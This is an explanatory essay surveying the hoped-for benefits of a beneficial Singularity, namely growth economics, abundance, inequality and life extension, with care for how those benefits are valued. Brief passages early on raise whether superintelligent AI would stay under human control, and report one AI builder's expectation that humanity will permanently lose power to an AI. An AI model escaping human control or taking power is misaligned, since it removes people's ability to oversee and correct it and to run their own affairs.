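# What a Beneficial Singularity Would Look Like: The Hoped-For Benefits and How Values Change Their Ranking

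## What "a beneficial Singularity" means and where the hopes come from

The technological singularity, usually called "the Singularity", is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence beyond the human level changes the world faster and further than people can foresee. Most accounts centre on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every mental task. Predictions of the outcome range from human extinction to the end of disease, poverty and compulsory work. The statistician I. J. Good described both extremes in his 1959 report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He predicted that people would hand all the problems of science over to machines and would no longer need to work. He thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

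Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, found the word "singularity" in a 1950s remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, who said that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching a singularity beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, as when one divides by zero.

### Three senses of the word

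Since then the word has taken on at least three meanings, which Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and its risks, called the intelligence explosion, the event horizon and accelerating change. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, links these to Good, Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, respectively.

The idea of an intelligence explosion starts with an "ultraintelligent machine", which Good defined in 1965 as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a modern restatement from the research group Forethought, breaks this loop into parts: AI might improve AI software, chip technology, or chip production.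 Software will probably come first, since training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. Whether software improvements alone could keep the process accelerating is an open question.

Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "Singularity" to mean a limit on prediction, "a point where our old models must be discarded". He compared the change to the gap between humans and the lower animals. He thought it could come from computers, networks, people working through very close links to computers, or people with biologically improved brains. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

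In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He saw it as the steep part of a long trend. In his models, the rate of progress doubles every decade. If we measure progress in years at the rate of 2000, and count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, the first decade of the century contains 20 years of progress, the second 40, the tenth 10,240, and the whole century about 20,000. The entire twentieth century came to about 20 in the same unit. The arithmetic is correct, but the unit is doubtful because nobody can measure "a year of progress" across medicine, computing and everything else at once.

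How useful a list of benefits is depends on which sense of "Singularity" is meant. If nobody can see past the Singularity, a list written today is close to worthless. Vinge partly resolved this problem by distinguishing "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Promises of cures and cheap energy mostly require only the weak kind. Human researchers might well have found these things anyway, given enough time, so a forecaster can say something about them. But Vinge thought the strong kind was the better guide to the world after the Singularity, and nothing in the lists really rebuts that view.

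### What "beneficial" assumes

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. This is his most famous sentence, and some quotations leave out the condition. Vinge doubted that the condition could be met, writing that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

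People who describe the benefits generally assume that the proviso holds. In *The Benefits of a Successful Singularity*, an article for the magazine GOOD from around the end of 2009, Anissimov explicitly assumed that programmers had worked out how to build intelligent machines and make them friendly to humans, then asked what the benefits would be. A description of a beneficial Singularity is therefore a conditional forecast. It can show what success would be worth, but not how likely success is.

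A benefit also has to be measured against a baseline, the future that would otherwise have happened. Medicine would keep improving without superintelligence. If ordinary research would find a certain cure in 2080 and superintelligence finds it in 2035, the gain is forty-five years' worth of patients, which is enormous but much less than the cure for all time. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is unusually clear about his baseline. He predicts that AI will bring about in five to ten years the progress that human biologists would otherwise make over the next 50 to 100. The whole of a good counts as gain only if ordinary research would never have delivered it.

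Whether a Singularity is beneficial also depends on who benefits. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes the science-fiction writer David Brin, who reserved the term "positive singularity" for a change that gives normal human beings every opportunity to take part and makes nothing compulsory. Vinge was less sure that this would happen, even in a kind world. He wrote that machines that amplified the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that everyone else might be treated well but only appear to be in charge. He also doubted how far the elite would benefit, because a person whose mind grew for thousands of years would end up with little fellow-feeling for the person they had once been. It is then hard to say that the original person benefited.

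People have the same worry today, when many in the industry think self-improving AI may be months away. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the large laboratories. The builder expected humanity to lose power permanently to an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, but preferred this to his greatest fear, that everyone might die. Such a world could still bring cures and wealth, but whether it would be a beneficial Singularity depends on how much one values people running their own affairs.

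The promises are also easier to compare if we separate final goods, which are worth having for their own sake, from instrumental goods, which are worth having for what they lead to. A painkiller is an instrumental good because it brings relief, which is a final good. Listing both as benefits counts the same thing twice. The painkiller is worth nothing to someone who has no pain, because its value depends on the relief it brings.

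### The mechanism behind the promises

Nearly all the promised benefits would come from making research fast, cheap and copyable. Anissimov began with speed, comparing neurons, which fire about 200 times a second, with transistors, which can switch more than two billion times. These are different events, so the ratio is weak evidence of how fast a machine would think. His argument about copying is stronger. Once someone has the software for intelligence, adding hardware adds researchers, a principle he summed up as "instant intelligence, just add computing power". By comparison, each human scientist takes more than twenty years to raise and train.

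Amodei's version is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment through a computer. The copies could work on separate problems or collaborate on one, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He based that figure on how quickly the language models of 2024 read and wrote, so it is better grounded than an estimate from comparing neurons with transistors.

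Thinking is only one input to discovery, however. In economics, the marginal return to an input is how much an extra unit of it adds when the other inputs stay the same. More pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei lists five things that would limit progress when intelligence is plentiful. Cells and machines run at limited speeds. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and governments slow things down, sometimes for good reason. Finally, the laws of physics set limits that intelligence can't remove.

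Suppose a project takes ten years, with six spent thinking and four spent waiting for experiments to finish. If the thinking were a hundred times faster, the six years would shrink to about three weeks, but the project would still take slightly over four years. Extra copies of the researcher would not shorten the wait, though they could run thousands of such projects side by side. Amodei also expects intelligence to get around some of the obstacles over time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on live animals.

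The benefits should therefore arrive in a rough order. Those that need only a discovery should come first, and those that depend on distribution, consent or enemies making peace should come later, if at all. Anissimov did not make this distinction and listed politics and diplomacy alongside medicine and physics as solvable problems. Amodei does make it. He is more confident about new technologies than about growth in poor countries, and he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace or democracy.

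### How the list of benefits took shape

The early hopes were few and very large. Good hoped for solved science and freedom from work. Vinge added a golden age of continuing progress and lifetimes as long as the universe could be made to last. The original version of his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) also describes a helper with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. Vinge wrote that one of his own wishes might be to become such a being. In 2005, Kurzweil promised vastly larger minds and lives as long as people want, although he called the coming era "neither utopian nor dystopian".

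Anissimov described this in terms a general reader could picture. The gains he named were wealth and knowledge, which are mainly instrumental goods in the terms above. The whole planet would live at a Western standard or better, on clean power from plants that automatic systems build and maintain. He thought this likely if AI came, but he worried about whether wisdom would keep pace, whether people could avoid conflict amid abundance, and which goals a civilisation with that much power should pursue. He left these questions open, suggesting that humans and machines together might get closer to an answer.

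Amodei wrote about the dangers of the same technology in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he found it deeply unclear whether social, political and technological systems are mature enough to handle the coming power.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil puts the hopes in sequence. He expects material abundance to come first and shift attention to the next obstacle, the frailty of the body. People then defeat ageing and later enlarge their brains by connecting them to computers, which brings on the Singularity around 2045. All of this depends on people meeting the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges along the way, and he writes that human survival is in question if they fail.

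Elsewhere, according to *Positive visions for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the stated hopes had been getting smaller as the technology drew nearer. People who thought extinction likely focused on avoiding it, people in policy did not want to sound strange, and recent progress drew attention towards concrete machine learning research. DeepMind had started out with a much larger ambition, which its co-founder Demis Hassabis described as "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else".

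Amodei wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* partly to supply the missing picture of a good future with AI. It covers physical health, mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. He kept space travel and mind uploading (copying a person's mind into software) out of the main picture because he thought such talk carries unstated assumptions about which future is desirable and puts most people off. He granted that his own picture rests on values that not everyone shares, but he also found something "overdetermined" about it, as if many different attempts to imagine a good world would produce roughly the same picture.

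The resemblance between the lists is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because their writers belong to a small circle. Kurzweil's 2005 chapter opens one section with a quotation from Anissimov. Anissimov worked for the Singularity Institute, which promoted research on friendly AI. Kurzweil works at Google, and Amodei runs a company that sells AI. Amodei himself noted that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits. The writers' agreement is good evidence of what people in that circle want.

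Stephen Cave, who directs a research centre on the future of intelligence at Cambridge, wrote *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026) for Google DeepMind's institute. He argues that if AI is to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want, and that the turmoil of the twentieth century is a reason to be humble as well as hopeful.

The hopes are for eight goods. Most are valued mainly as means to other ends, so people with quite different aims can want all eight and still rank them differently. Long life and knowledge are the hardest to classify as means or ends.

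| Good | What it promises | Mainly final or instrumental |
|---|---|---|
| Material abundance | A rich-country standard of living or better for everyone | Instrumental |
| Health | Prevention or cure of most diseases | Instrumental, though feeling well is a final good |
| Long life | Many more healthy years, perhaps as many as a person wants | Final for those who value being alive as such, otherwise instrumental |
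| Less suffering and improved minds | Cures for most mental illness, and richer everyday experience | Final |
| Knowledge | Answers to open questions in science | Instrumental, and final for those who value understanding itself |
| Peace | Less war and better government | Instrumental |
| Protection from catastrophe | A lower risk of disasters that end or cripple civilisation | Instrumental |
| Freedom from work | An income and free time without the need for a job | Instrumental |

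## Material abundance

### Three claims that share a name

People who promise abundance may mean that the economy would grow much faster than it does now. They may instead mean that food, housing, energy and medicine would become so cheap that nobody went without, or that scarcity would end altogether and everyone could have whatever they wanted. An economy can grow very fast while some people in it stay hungry, so evidence for faster growth doesn't establish that everyone's basic needs would be met. Meeting those needs wouldn't end scarcity either, because people who have enough to eat can still compete for the same house by the sea.

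Anissimov and Mijic called intelligence that anyone can copy onto new hardware "a recipe for explosive economic growth". Economists usually call growth explosive when world output rises by at least 30% in a year. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts American growth at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years. An economy takes about 116 years to grow tenfold at 2% a year, but just under nine at 30%. Much of the benefit of explosive growth is therefore reaching the same wealth about a century sooner than ordinary growth would allow, which matters most to people who would otherwise not live to see it.

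### Growth when machines can replace labour

Economists describe an economy with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a common one in which output Y depends on technology A, labour L and capital K (machines, buildings and computers):

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

If capital doubles while the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 23%, because the same people have to run twice as many machines. If labour and capital both double, so does output. A country can turn part of this year's output into more machines, but it can't turn it into more workers. In the long run, growth per person therefore has to come from better technology.

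An AI system that can do a worker's job removes this limit, because a company can build one. Labour becomes something to invest in, like capital, and the economy can expand as fast as it can reinvest. Erdil and Besiroglu worked out how cheap a digital worker would have to be for growth to become explosive. Using a common estimate of how much computation the human brain does, they calculated that a digital worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. At that cost, growth passes 30% a year if the economy invests about a fifth of its output, which is a normal rate for a Western country. But if the brain does ten times as much computation, which is within the range of expert estimates, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots. However, hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years.

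Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reduce the argument to its simplest form:

Y = AK + BL

Here A is instead the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and B is the output of one worker. The two terms are added together, so a shortage of people doesn't limit what machines can produce. Even if A never changes, output grows exponentially because machines build more machines. If research also raises A, growth speeds up, and the number of machines might double one year and triple the next.

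Research creates a further loop. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so an economy with twice the workers, machines and researchers can more than double its output. But ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Erdil and Besiroglu used an estimate of how quickly this happens in the United States to calculate that growth would still keep accelerating if doubling all the inputs that people can build raised output by at least 60%. Doubling labour and capital together seems to raise output by well over 60% in today's economies. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warned against much confidence in that figure because it relies on applying economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

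### The bottleneck objection

Jones points out that a desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers calculate almost instantly, but a person still has to decide what to calculate. Economists call slow tasks like this weak links, because production depends on every task and the slowest ones limit total output.

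Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this. Their formula uses the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

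Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. At that value, unlimited free software would add less than 1% to American output, because software makes up only about 2% of the economy. Labour receives about two thirds of national income. If AI did half of that work infinitely well, covering tasks that account for a third of national income, output would rise by less than a fifth.

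Erdil and Besiroglu used a similar formula, but in their example output rises 100-fold even though people still have to do 10% of tasks. The gap is partly due to automating 90% of tasks instead of a third, and to a higher σ of 0.5. The rest arises because Erdil and Besiroglu let all of the economy's workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks, while Jones and Tonetti hold the output of those tasks fixed. If the freed resources also move in Jones and Tonetti's example, the gain rises from less than 20% to nearly 80%. That is too generous, since a programmer can't quickly become a competent nurse, but many people would retrain over a decade or two. Erdil and Besiroglu's 100-fold figure is generous too, because it assumes unlimited machine labour on the automated tasks. They estimate that all the computers in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

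In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13% above its old trend. If every machine instead improves as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. If people always had to do 5% of the work, infinite automation of the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at their remaining tasks.

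These simulations rest on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines had taken over in each period since 1950. When they halve the resulting rate of automation, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Critics of the weak-link models doubt that bottlenecks would last. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti use a single stock of ideas to improve every task at once. In practice, the bottleneck task is also the most profitable to automate, so companies would aim their research at it. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that if companies automate a steady 1% of tasks a year, growth looks ordinary for decades and becomes very fast only near the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear. A long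 period of unimpressive growth would therefore be weak evidence against a later growth explosion.

Replies of this kind work only if machines can take over the last tasks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking the machines' work as the task most likely to remain. If AI does 99% of the work but people have to verify the result, human checking limits the whole economy. The paper also reports the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. The figure falls below 0.53% once he allows for tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success for a machine to learn from.

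*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. In its simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which growth slows because the share of research that only humans can do shrinks too slowly. The results are compatible because the two cases differ in how fast the last human tasks are automated, and economists have very little data on that.

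Even after research is fully automated, extra researchers would have to wait for experiments. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that progress would then depend on how quickly the technology for dividing research into parallel tasks improves. He still thinks an explosion is likely once machines do all the research, so his argument mainly weakens forecasts of when it would come.

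### Institutions and the pace of change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that use lags decades behind invention where safety is at stake.

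Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that rules would hold growth down for long. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines. People smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and the government eventually gave up. A country that refused AI would also fall behind its rivals in wealth and military power. This argument is good for traded goods and weapons but weaker for housing and medical care. A robot that builds houses for almost nothing doesn't lower rents in a city that forbids new houses, and voters who own homes often support such bans. Making necessities cheap therefore depends more on institutions than growth does.

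Kapoor and colleagues don't treat these obstacles as permanent. They want to know whether simulations could replace some drug tests and how regulators could work faster, and they criticise people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake.

Most growth forecasts are far below 30%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the American public. The median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5% a year. The economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all software engineers and robots can work in any home. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that even in that scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% in 2050, a rate that doubles the economy every 20 years. The economists' caution follows from the bottleneck argument, but it is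 hard to reconcile with robots that can do nearly all physical work, because such robots would leave few bottlenecks.

### What stays scarce

An economy full of machines would have a great deal of room to grow before it ran short of land or energy. Trammell and Korinek note that sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land.

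Trammell and Korinek also calculate how fast output would grow if a natural resource stayed fixed and accounted for 5% of the economy. The fixed resource stops growth from accelerating forever, but growth can still be much faster than usual. If technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by about 1.5% a year when machines are the only thing people can accumulate and they earn a third of income. It grows by 20% a year when machines can also replace labour, so that 95% of the economy consists of things people can build.

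Particular places would still be scarce, since solar panels in a desert don't help someone who wants to live beside Central Park. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists other things that advanced AI might leave scarce, including human attention, care and trusted institutions. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Imas expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, where customers are paying partly for a person's involvement. He told the podcaster Patel that because humans are naturally scarce, things that need a human will stay scarce too. People would still want a human priest, childminder or tennis champion even if a machine could do the job better.

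Status is scarcer still, because it depends on other people having less of it. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called goods of this kind positional. A degree helps someone get a good job partly because other applicants don't have one. If everyone gets the degree, employers ask for a higher one, and people study longer for the same jobs. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. Growth can't give everyone more positional goods, and it can raise their price, because richer people have more to spend on outbidding each other.

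Solnick and Hemenway (1998) tried to measure how much people care about their position relative to others in *Is more always better?* They asked 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, the respondent earned $50,000 a year and other people earned $25,000. In the second, the respondent earned $100,000 and other people earned $200,000. About half chose the first, giving up half of their real income to earn more than others. Position mattered even more for attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least for holidays.

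This was a hypothetical choice by people at one university, and some may have ignored the instruction about prices and worried that richer neighbours would push up rents. The finding about holidays is more encouraging for advocates of abundance. If people value time off mostly for its own sake, a society that takes its gains as free time will lose less of them to competition than one that takes them as income. Some scarcity will always remain, because not everyone can be above average.

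### Why a high average need not reach everyone

The World Bank estimated that about 800 million people were living on less than $3 a day in 2025. Giving each of them $3 a day would cost just under $900 billion a year in the Bank's purchasing-power dollars, which is well under 1% of world output. The world already produces enough to end this kind of poverty, so more production would not necessarily end it.

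The formula Y = AK + BL shows how the gap could widen. Suppose that workers produce 100 units a year and machines produce 50, and that the stock of machines grows by 30% a year. After 20 years, the machines produce about 9,500 units a year and average income has risen 64-fold, but the workers still earn 100 units between them, about 1% of the total. The rest goes to whoever owns the machines. A public fund that owned a tenth of the machines would then pay out more than nine times the workers' total wages.

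Wages could rise or fall rather than stay flat. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines and people are good but imperfect substitutes, abundant machines make human work more valuable and wages rise. But wages could fall if investors find robots so profitable that they stop buying the equipment that makes human workers productive. We can't predict from economic theory alone which will happen.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation would probably make inequality keep growing. Until now, capital has needed labour. Someone who keeps acquiring hammers eventually runs out of people to use them, so the return on hammers falls and wages rise. If hammers could swing themselves, a shortage of workers would no longer lower the return, and fortunes would grow for as long as their owners kept saving. Trammell and Patel conclude that a progressive worldwide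 tax on capital is essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) replies that the argument depends on many factors, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax on capital.

Inequality between countries might grow too. Poor countries have often caught up by offering cheap labour to foreign companies, as China did. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview with Trammell, raises the possibility that this will stop working. Companies have no reason to move a factory to where labour is cheap if the factory needs no workers. This is a serious problem for the promise to raise the entire planet to Western living standards, because most of the people it is meant to help live in countries that own few of the machines.

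Korinek and Lockwood (2026) examine ways to spread the gains, including taxes on robots and computing power, national investment funds, and windfall clauses, under which AI companies promise to share exceptionally large profits. They compare taxing autonomous AI systems to harvesting a resource that grows. A heavy tax now leaves less to grow and tax later, so the best rate depends on how much people care about the future. In the survey of forecasts, economists expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, up from 71.2% in 2025, which implies that they did not expect governments to redistribute much.

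### Whether money improves lives

In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit, using a phone app that asked people at random moments how they felt. Kahneman and Killingsworth then analysed the app's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a referee. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three studied 33,391 employed American adults and found that the pattern depended on how happy people already were. Among the least happy 15 to 20%, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. For most other people it kept rising, by roughly the same amount with each doubling of income. Among the happiest 30%, it rose faster above $100,000.

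People with household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 were only about five points apart on a 100-point scale. The study can't show that money caused the difference, since cheerful or healthy people may find it easier to earn more.

Experiments that hand out money at random avoid this problem. The research organisation OpenResearch, which published its first results in 2024, gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. The larger payments raised household income by about 40%. Recipients spent more, mainly on food, rent and transport. In the first year they were less stressed and had less trouble affording food, but these gains faded by the second year, and the researchers found no improvement in physical health.

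In much poorer places, money can do far more. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker et al., 2025) examines a programme that gave more than 10,500 poor households in Kenya a single payment of $1,000 each, in villages chosen at random. Infant deaths fell by 48%, and far more women gave birth in hospital. The gains were largest among families who received the money around the time of a birth and lived near a clinic with a doctor.

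Cash trials may understate how much general abundance would help poor people. The Kenyan families could buy better care because a clinic already existed, whereas a country that became rich would build more clinics. The trials may also overstate the benefit to people who are already comfortable, because someone who gets $1,000 a month in a trial moves ahead of their neighbours, which wouldn't happen if everyone's income rose.

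### How much an extra dollar is worth

These results fit the common view that a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one. The benefit of material abundance would depend largely on utility curvature, which is how quickly extra income loses value as a person gets richer.

When one person's income rises from $2,000 to $20,000 a year and another's from $60,000 to $600,000, both incomes rise tenfold. If well-being (utility) rises with the logarithm of income c, the two people gain equally, because every tenfold rise adds the same amount of utility. If utility is instead −1/c, which flattens faster as income rises, the poorer person gains 1/2,000 − 1/20,000 = 0.00045 and the richer one gains 1/60,000 − 1/600,000 = 0.000015, so the poorer person's gain is 30 times as large. Under this second formula, raising the poorer person's income from $2,000 to about $2,062 does as much good as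 raising the richer person's from $60,000 to $600,000.

*The marginal utility of income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008) used surveys of happiness and life satisfaction in more than 50 countries to estimate how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. The estimate was 1.26, on a scale where 0 means that every dollar is worth the same, 1 means that utility is logarithmic and 2 means that utility is −1/c.

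| Curvature | What it means | Poorer person's gain divided by richer person's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every dollar is worth the same to everyone | 1/30 |
| 1 | Utility is the logarithm of income | 1 |
| 1.26 | Estimate by Layard, Mayraz and Nickell | 2.4 |
| 2 | Utility is −1/c | 30 |

Estimates like this assume that people in different countries use the answer scale the same way. They also leave out people who died of poverty, so they may understate how much the very poor benefit from money. Curvature also affects how much risk people should accept to get rich. For someone who earns $60,000 and has a curvature of 2, a tenfold rise in income provides 90% of the benefit that unlimited extra money would.

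## Health and longer life

Health tends to matter more to people as they get richer. The economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones argued in 2007 that an extra year of life, unlike an extra dollar, keeps its value as incomes rise, so richer societies spend a growing share of their income on medicine. Advocates of a Singularity expect AI to provide two things that money cannot yet buy, a cure for Alzheimer's disease and a way to stop aging.

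### Curing diseases, slowing ageing and reversing it

Curing a disease removes one cause of illness or death. Extending healthspan, the years a person lives in good health, means delaying illness, even if the person still dies at the same age. Slowing ageing would make the whole body deteriorate more slowly, and so delay many diseases at once. Reversing ageing would mean making old tissue young again. One approach uses Yamanaka factors, proteins that can turn ordinary cells into stem cells. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new GPT-4b micro model optimizes proteins for longevity research* describes a language model that OpenAI built with the start-up Retro Biosciences to improve these proteins.

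Slowing ageing would help young people most. An 80-year-old who aged more slowly would stay frail for longer, and only reversing ageing would make them strong again. Slowing ageing could also prolong illness along with health. If every stage of life took twice as long, someone who would have had 65 healthy years and 15 years of illness would have 130 healthy years and 30 years of illness.

### How the risk of death sets the length of life

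In rich countries, an adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, a pattern that the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. A simple version of his formula is

h(x) = 0.0007 × 2^((x − 30)/8)

where h(x) is the chance that a person aged x dies within a year. The risk is 0.07% at 30, about 1.1% at 62 and 9% at 86. Someone who faces these risks from the age of 30 can expect about 49 more years, which is close to what Americans actually get.

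The formula shows why curing diseases one at a time adds little to the average lifespan. Cancer causes about a fifth of American deaths. If it caused a fifth of deaths at every age, a perfect cure would lower each person's risk of dying to what it was about two and a half years earlier, and would lengthen the average life by about that much. Many of the people it saved would be old and would die of something else fairly soon.

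| What changes from age 30 | Expected further years of life |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49 |
| Nobody dies of cancer | 52 |
| The risk of death halves at every age | 57 |
| The risk falls by nine tenths at every age | 76 |
| The risk doubles every 16 years instead of every 8 | 84 |
| The risk stays at 0.07% for ever | About 1,400 |

Halving the speed of ageing would therefore add more years than preventing nine deaths in ten at every age.

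In the last row, the yearly risk never changes, so the expected number of years is one divided by the risk, just as a die with a one-in-six chance of landing on six takes six throws on average to do so. This gives 1/0.0007, or about 1,430 years. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rounds this to 1,400 and uses it in a model of how much risk the benefits of AI would justify. He puts the yearly risk for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries at 0.05 to 0.08%, which gives 1,250 to 2,000 years.

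Lifespans would vary widely around this average. About 7% of people would die in the first century and half within 990 years, while 10% would live for more than 3,200 years. Someone who had lived for 500 years could expect another 1,400, because their risk of dying would be no higher than before.

Bostrom considers the estimate conservative because accidents and other external causes account for most deaths among young adults, and superintelligence might make those rarer too. But an additional 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that killed everyone would cut the estimate to about 590 years. Small personal risks would also matter more. A one-in-a-million chance of death reduces life expectancy by about 26 minutes for someone with 50 years left, but would reduce it by about 12 hours for someone with 1,400 years left. People who expected to live that long might become very cautious.

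### Longevity escape velocity

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medical progress adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. Reaching it would not require a single treatment that lasts 1,400 years, because later treatments could add to the gains from earlier ones. According to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025), the biological theorist Aubrey de Grey coined the phrase in 2004.

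Suppose a 70-year-old can expect 15 more years of life and uses up one every year. If medicine adds six months each year, she will live another 30 years. If it adds more than a year each year, she will have more time left at 71 than she had at 70. A treatment that provided 20 good years could keep her alive until the next one.

A 70-year-old could still die next week, since life expectancy is only an average. Progress would also have to help people of that age, because a country can raise its life expectancy at birth by saving infants without lengthening the lives of older people.

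Kurzweil predicts that "diligent people" will reach this point by around 2030, as quoted in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (Sarosiek, 2025). Amodei suggests that people might reach it once they live to 150, but says there is no guarantee that biology allows it.

### Why Amodei expects biology to speed up

Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years depends on his view that a few broad discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. His examples include CRISPR, a technique for editing genes in living organisms, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms immune cells to attack diseases such as cancer. If most other advances follow from discoveries like these, AI could speed up the whole field by making such discoveries more often.

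Amodei thinks a shortage of good ideas holds such discoveries back. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Since most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, many AI systems could work on them at the same time. He estimates that AI could make them at least ten times as often, but doubts it could make them a hundred times as often, because some experiments have to follow others and cells and animals take time to grow.

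The argument from CRISPR has a selection problem, because people remember the neglected ideas that worked and forget the many more that would have failed. A biologist in 1990 knew thousands of odd facts about bacteria and had no easy way to tell which one would matter. An AI that had read everything would probably choose better, but it would still have to test its choices in a laboratory. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei, argues that his timetable requires much faster experiments and better data.

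Drug trials are another obstacle. Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, since researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

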